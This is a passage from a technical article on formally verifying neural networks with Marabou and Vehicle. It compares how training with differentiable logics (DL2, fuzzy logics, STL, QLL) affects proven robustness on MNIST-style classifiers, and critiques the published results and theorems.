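The main difficulty is the function max(0, x), which has a bend at 0. It is linear on either side of the bend, so Marabou can split the problem into cases and solve each one with linear programming. In the small network above, when x ≥ 0.5, the second node is 0 and the first is at most 0.1. When x < 0.5, the first node is 0 and the second is at most 0.1. The output therefore never exceeds 0.1, which proves that it stays below 0.15, for example.

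Each additional node can double the number of cases. The network that Flinkow and colleagues checked in 2025 had two convolutional layers with 4 and 8 filters, a layer of 16 nodes and a layer of 10 outputs. The 16 nodes alone allow 65,536 combinations. Marabou can skip many of them by calculating bounds on each node's value, since a node that can't become negative needs no split. But the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently, and many verifiers can't handle large networks. With unlimited time, Marabou would always find either a proof or a counterexample. Flinkow and colleagues stopped it after 30 seconds per image, so it gave no answer for some images.

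Vehicle is a language for writing the property. It translates the property into queries for the verifier Marabou, runs them, and can pass the result to Agda, a program for checking mathematical proofs. Vehicle can also generate a penalty for training, but Flinkow and colleagues used their own code for that. This meant the property was written twice, and a mistake in either version could make Marabou check a different property from the one used in training.

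The tools also limit which properties a researcher can check. The robustness property from the 2025 training experiments compares the network's outputs for two images, and the tools could not handle properties that involve two runs of the network. Marabou also didn't support softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities. Flinkow and colleagues therefore chose a property of a single raw score.

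### The 2025 check of 500 images

The property required the raw score of the correct digit to be at least 3 whenever each pixel changed by at most 0.4. Flinkow and colleagues trained one network without a logic, one with DL2 and one with the fuzzy comparison rule, then checked each network at five radii. Each cell gives three counts of images, for which Marabou proved the property, disproved it, and ran out of time respectively.

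| Radius ε | No logic | DL2 | Fuzzy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 195 / 196 / 109 | 495 / 1 / 4 | 498 / 1 / 1 |
| 0.2 | 3 / 441 / 56 | 384 / 29 / 87 | 368 / 29 / 103 |
| 0.3 | 0 / 500 / 0 | 183 / 148 / 169 | 157 / 144 / 199 |
| 0.35 | 0 / 500 / 0 | 117 / 228 / 155 | 84 / 225 / 191 |
| 0.4 | 0 / 500 / 0 | 73 / 283 / 144 | 27 / 266 / 207 |

For networks trained with either logic, Marabou proved the property at a radius of 0.2 for about three quarters of the images, compared with 3 of 500 images for the network trained without a logic. Prediction accuracy fell slightly, from 96.50% without a logic to 93.07% with DL2 and 94.87% with the fuzzy rule.

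At the trained radius of 0.4, the paper reports verified satisfaction of 20.51% for DL2 (73 of 356 queries) and 9.22% for the fuzzy rule (27 of 293), excluding queries that timed out. Over all 500 images, the property was proved for 14.6% with DL2 and 5.4% with the fuzzy rule. If it also held for every image whose query timed out, those figures would be 43.4% and 46.8%. The check therefore doesn't establish which network satisfied the property more often at this radius.

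A search can give a misleading result, as it did for the network trained without a logic. The network's constraint security was 79.68%, yet Marabou found a violation near each of the 500 images, even at the smaller radius of 0.3. Flinkow and colleagues explain the high constraint security by saying that the property is easy to satisfy, because a network can give every digit a raw score above 3. This can't explain why the search and Marabou gave such different results, because both tested the same property. A more likely reason is that the penalty is flat wherever the raw score is above 3, so the search had no gradient to follow.

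The property itself is also weak. A network that gives all ten digits a raw score of 10 for every image satisfies it without being able to tell the digits apart. Flinkow and colleagues suggest also limiting the other nine scores, which would take ten queries per image instead of one. Even a proof for all 10,000 test images would not cover images outside their neighbourhoods.

### The 2026 comparison

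In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues verified networks trained with DL2, the four fuzzy logics, the STL operator of Varnai and Dimarogonas, and Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL). They trained five networks for each combination, with the same settings for every logic. Training took about 3 days and 17 hours, and verification took 8 days and 19 hours.

They tested these properties:

- **Minimum score:** the raw score of the correct class is at least 0.7 on MNIST or 0.6 on Fashion-MNIST.
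- **Highest score:** the correct class has the highest raw score. The paper calls this classification robustness.
- **Clothing and footwear:** the correct class scores at least as high as every class in the other group. A shirt may be mistaken for a coat but not for a sandal.
- **Not both:** the network never reports two opposite faces of a die.
- **Exactly one:** the network reports exactly one face from each opposite pair.

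The table gives the percentage of images for which Marabou proved the property at the trained radius, with the average and standard deviation taken over the five runs. A timeout counts as not proved here, unlike in the 2025 percentages. The table uses ν = 5 for STL and p = 5 for QLL, though the researchers also tried other settings.

| Property | No logic | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
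| Minimum score, MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 2.0 ± 1.9 | 24.2 ± 10.3 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 93.4 ± 9.4 |
| Minimum score, Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 15.2 ± 9.3 | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 99.0 ± 1.0 |
| Highest score, MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 46.0 ± 23.2 |
| Highest score, Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 23.2 ± 9.6 |
| Clothing and footwear, ε = 0.1 | 19.0 ± 0.0 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 25.8 ± 11.9 | 87.2 ± 12.3 |
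| Not both, ε = 4/255 | 12.4 ± 12.1 | 13.5 ± 16.2 | 73.5 ± 19.0 | 69.7 ± 17.4 |
| Exactly one, ε = 4/255 | 6.2 ± 6.2 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 10.6 ± 9.1 | 14.7 ± 10.3 |

The paper reports results for the fuzzy logics on only three of these:

| Property | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product | Yager, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, MNIST | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Not both | 12.4 ± 12.1 | 12.4 ± 12.1 | 12.9 ± 13.2 | 11.8 ± 11.3 |
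| Exactly one | 2.9 ± 4.2 | 5.9 ± 6.2 | 3.4 ± 3.4 | 3.4 ± 3.1 |

None of the fuzzy logics did noticeably better than training without a logic.

The tables in Flinkow and colleagues' paper don't support their claim that QLL led by a substantial margin on every property they tested. QLL and STL tied on the minimum score. On "not both", their best settings were almost equal, with 82.9% for QLL at p = 2 and 82.4% for STL at ν = 1. On "exactly one", QLL led STL by 4.1 points, which is less than the spread between runs, and the test set had only 68 images. QLL was clearly ahead on the highest score and on clothing and footwear, where it reached 97.4% with p = 1.

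DL2's result for the highest score on MNIST probably comes from a single successful run. For example, runs of 49%, 3%, 0%, 0% and 0% would produce the reported average of 10.4 and standard deviation of 21.6. Timeouts don't explain QLL's lead here. When the researchers used QLL's penalty to search for violations, they found none for 23.1% of the test images on networks trained with DL2 and 67.8% on those trained with QLL. Combined with the proofs, this puts the share of images for which the property holds at roughly 10% to 23% for DL2 and 46% to 68% for QLL.

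Even QLL's search missed many violations of the "exactly one" property. On the networks trained with QLL, it found no violations for about half of the test images, but Marabou disproved the property for 79.4%.

### Where QLL's advantage comes from

The minimum-score property is a single comparison, so it doesn't use "and" or "or". QLL and STL give it the same penalty, the threshold minus the score, which becomes negative once the property holds. DL2 replaces the negative values with 0, so it has no gradient once the property holds. This difference alone accounts for the gap on MNIST between DL2's 24.2% and the 93.4% of the other two.

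For the highest score, QLL's penalty turns out to be a version of a standard loss. If yᵢ is the raw score of class i and y_c that of the correct class, the penalty is

(1/p) log Σ e^(p(yᵢ − y_c)),

where the sum runs over all ten classes. With p = 1, this equals minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, which is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. With p = 5, it is the cross-entropy after multiplying every raw score by 5, divided by 5. Training on this penalty at the worst image a search finds is therefore a rescaled form of adversarial training, a standard method that minimises cross-entropy at such images. The networks trained without a logic did not use adversarial training either, so the 46.0% doesn't show that QLL improves on it. The clothing and footwear property is better evidence for QLL, because its penalty compares the correct class only with the other group and isn't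 the usual classification loss.

The researchers who designed QLL also ran this comparison. They used fixed settings for every logic, so they could not tune only their own, but those settings, such as the small number of restarts per search, can still suit QLL better than the other logics. Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as purely demonstrative, given the small networks and simple properties.

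### Why fuzzy logic did worse than in 2025

The fuzzy rule reached 9.22% in 2025 at a radius of 0.4, while all four fuzzy logics had 0% in 2026 at a radius of 0.2. The smaller radius should have made the property easier to prove, and the networks were of similar size, so neither radius nor network size is likely to explain the drop.

The difference between the properties is a better explanation. In the 2025 experiments, the network had to keep one score above a fixed threshold, which it could do by raising all its scores. In the 2026 experiments, it had to keep the correct score above nine others, so raising all the scores equally didn't help. The 2026 experiments did not test the fuzzy logics on the minimum-score property, which is the closest to the one from 2025.

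The comparison rule also changed. The 2025 rule accepted raw scores, which can be any number. The 2026 formulas express "score i is at most score c" as "if i then c", using each logic's own implication. This requires truth degrees between 0 and 1, and the paper doesn't explain how it converts raw scores to them. The search also used fewer restarts than in 2025 and found few violations for the fuzzy networks to learn from. Because all of these changed at once, it isn't possible to tell from the two studies how much each one contributed.

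DL2's results were better at radii smaller than the one used in training. Its 2025 network trained at 0.4, and Marabou proved the property for 76.8% of all 500 images at 0.2 but only 14.6% at 0.4. In 2026, DL2's result for the minimum score on MNIST rose from 24.2% at the trained radius to 95.6% at half that radius. Part of this rise occurs because the property is easier to satisfy over a smaller region, as the result for networks trained without a logic also rose, from 2.0% to 66.6%. An engineer who needs a guarantee at a certain radius can still benefit from training at a larger one, though this may reduce accuracy.

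### What a small penalty tells you

Capucci and colleagues object to DL2's zero-penalty theorem because training never reaches a loss of exactly zero, and the theorem leaves small penalties unexplained.

The first part of this objection is too strong, because DL2's penalty can reach zero at individual inputs. For b ≥ 0.8, it is exactly 0 at b = 0.81. In the 2025 check, a constraint security of 100% means that DL2's penalty was exactly 0 at every input the search returned. The property still failed for more than half of the 500 images, because other inputs in their neighbourhoods violated it.

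A small DL2 penalty also limits how badly the property can be violated. If an "and" of several comparisons has a penalty of 0.05, none of them misses its threshold by more than 0.05, since the penalties are added and can't be negative. For an "or", the penalties are multiplied, so the guarantee becomes much weaker as the number of parts grows. With two parts, a penalty of 0.05 means that at least one part has a penalty of at most √0.05, or about 0.22. With ten parts, that limit rises to about 0.74.

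Capucci and colleagues propose a different solution, in which satisfaction is itself a matter of degree. In QLL, every proof has a numerical value called its validity, and the provability of a formula is the highest validity of any of its proofs. Their theorem says that

e^(−penalty) = provability

when the network's outputs supply the axioms. Suppose the controller's braking misses its limit by 0.2 and its throttle misses by 0.1. The axioms for the two requirements then have validities of e^(−0.2) = 0.819 and e^(−0.1) = 0.905. With p = 10, QLL's "and" has a penalty of 0.231, so its provability is 0.794. Every reduction in the penalty raises this number, whether or not the penalty ever reaches zero.

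The theorem gives each penalty a logical meaning, but it doesn't show how often the original property holds. It covers only propositional specifications, which can't include "for every nearby input". A network that violates the property can also have a lower penalty than one that satisfies it. For example, suppose the property is that the correct class has the highest score, and p = 5. If the correct class leads each of the nine others by 0.1, the property holds and the penalty is 0.373. If one other class leads the correct one by 0.1 and the rest are far behind, the property fails, but the penalty is only 0.195.

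This problem disappears as p grows to infinity, and Flinkow and colleagues prove that a formula is then true exactly when its penalty is at most 0. However, they count "if A then B" as true only when B's penalty is no larger than A's, which differs from the ordinary definition. Suppose the controller returns q = 0.7, b = 0.9 and t = 0.05, which satisfies the original specification. The premise has a penalty of −0.2 and the conclusion −0.05, so the implication has a penalty of 0.15 and counts as false. Writing the specification as "(not A) or B" gives −0.05 and avoids the error. The 2026 experiments avoid it too, because their only premises are the correct labels, which have infinite values.

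Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proven bound linking the size of the penalty after training to whether the property holds. Such a bound would be valuable because calculating a penalty takes much less computation than running a verifier.

### Certified training

Certified training replaces the search with an upper bound on the worst penalty across the whole neighbourhood, and trains the network to reduce that bound. Under DL2, a bound of zero proves that the property holds for every input in the neighbourhood.

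One simple method passes intervals through the network instead of single numbers. In the small network from the start of this section, x ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, so each node lies between 0 and 0.1, and the method bounds their sum at 0.2. The true maximum is 0.1, because the two nodes can't both be positive. The bound is valid but too high to prove that the output stays below 0.15, which Marabou could prove by splitting the cases. Training on a loose bound can therefore penalise a network that already satisfies its property, and may reduce accuracy.

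The same method can work with a differentiable logic. Suppose interval calculations show that, for all images near a given one, the controller's q lies between 0.6 and 0.8, b between 0.75 and 0.9, and t between 0.05 and 0.2. The worst combination is q = 0.8, b = 0.75 and t = 0.2, which gives a DL2 penalty of 0.3 × (0.05 + 0.1) = 0.045. Training can reduce this bound even if the controller obeys its specification on the original image. DL2's ordinary penalty is flat there, and a search may find nothing. The choice of logic still matters, because a bound of zero under Łukasiewicz or Yager doesn't prove that a specification containing "or" holds.

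Training on violations found by a search gives no formal guarantee, so in 2025 Flinkow and colleagues named certified training as their next step. Their 2026 comparison still relied on a search during training and used the verifier Marabou for the proofs.
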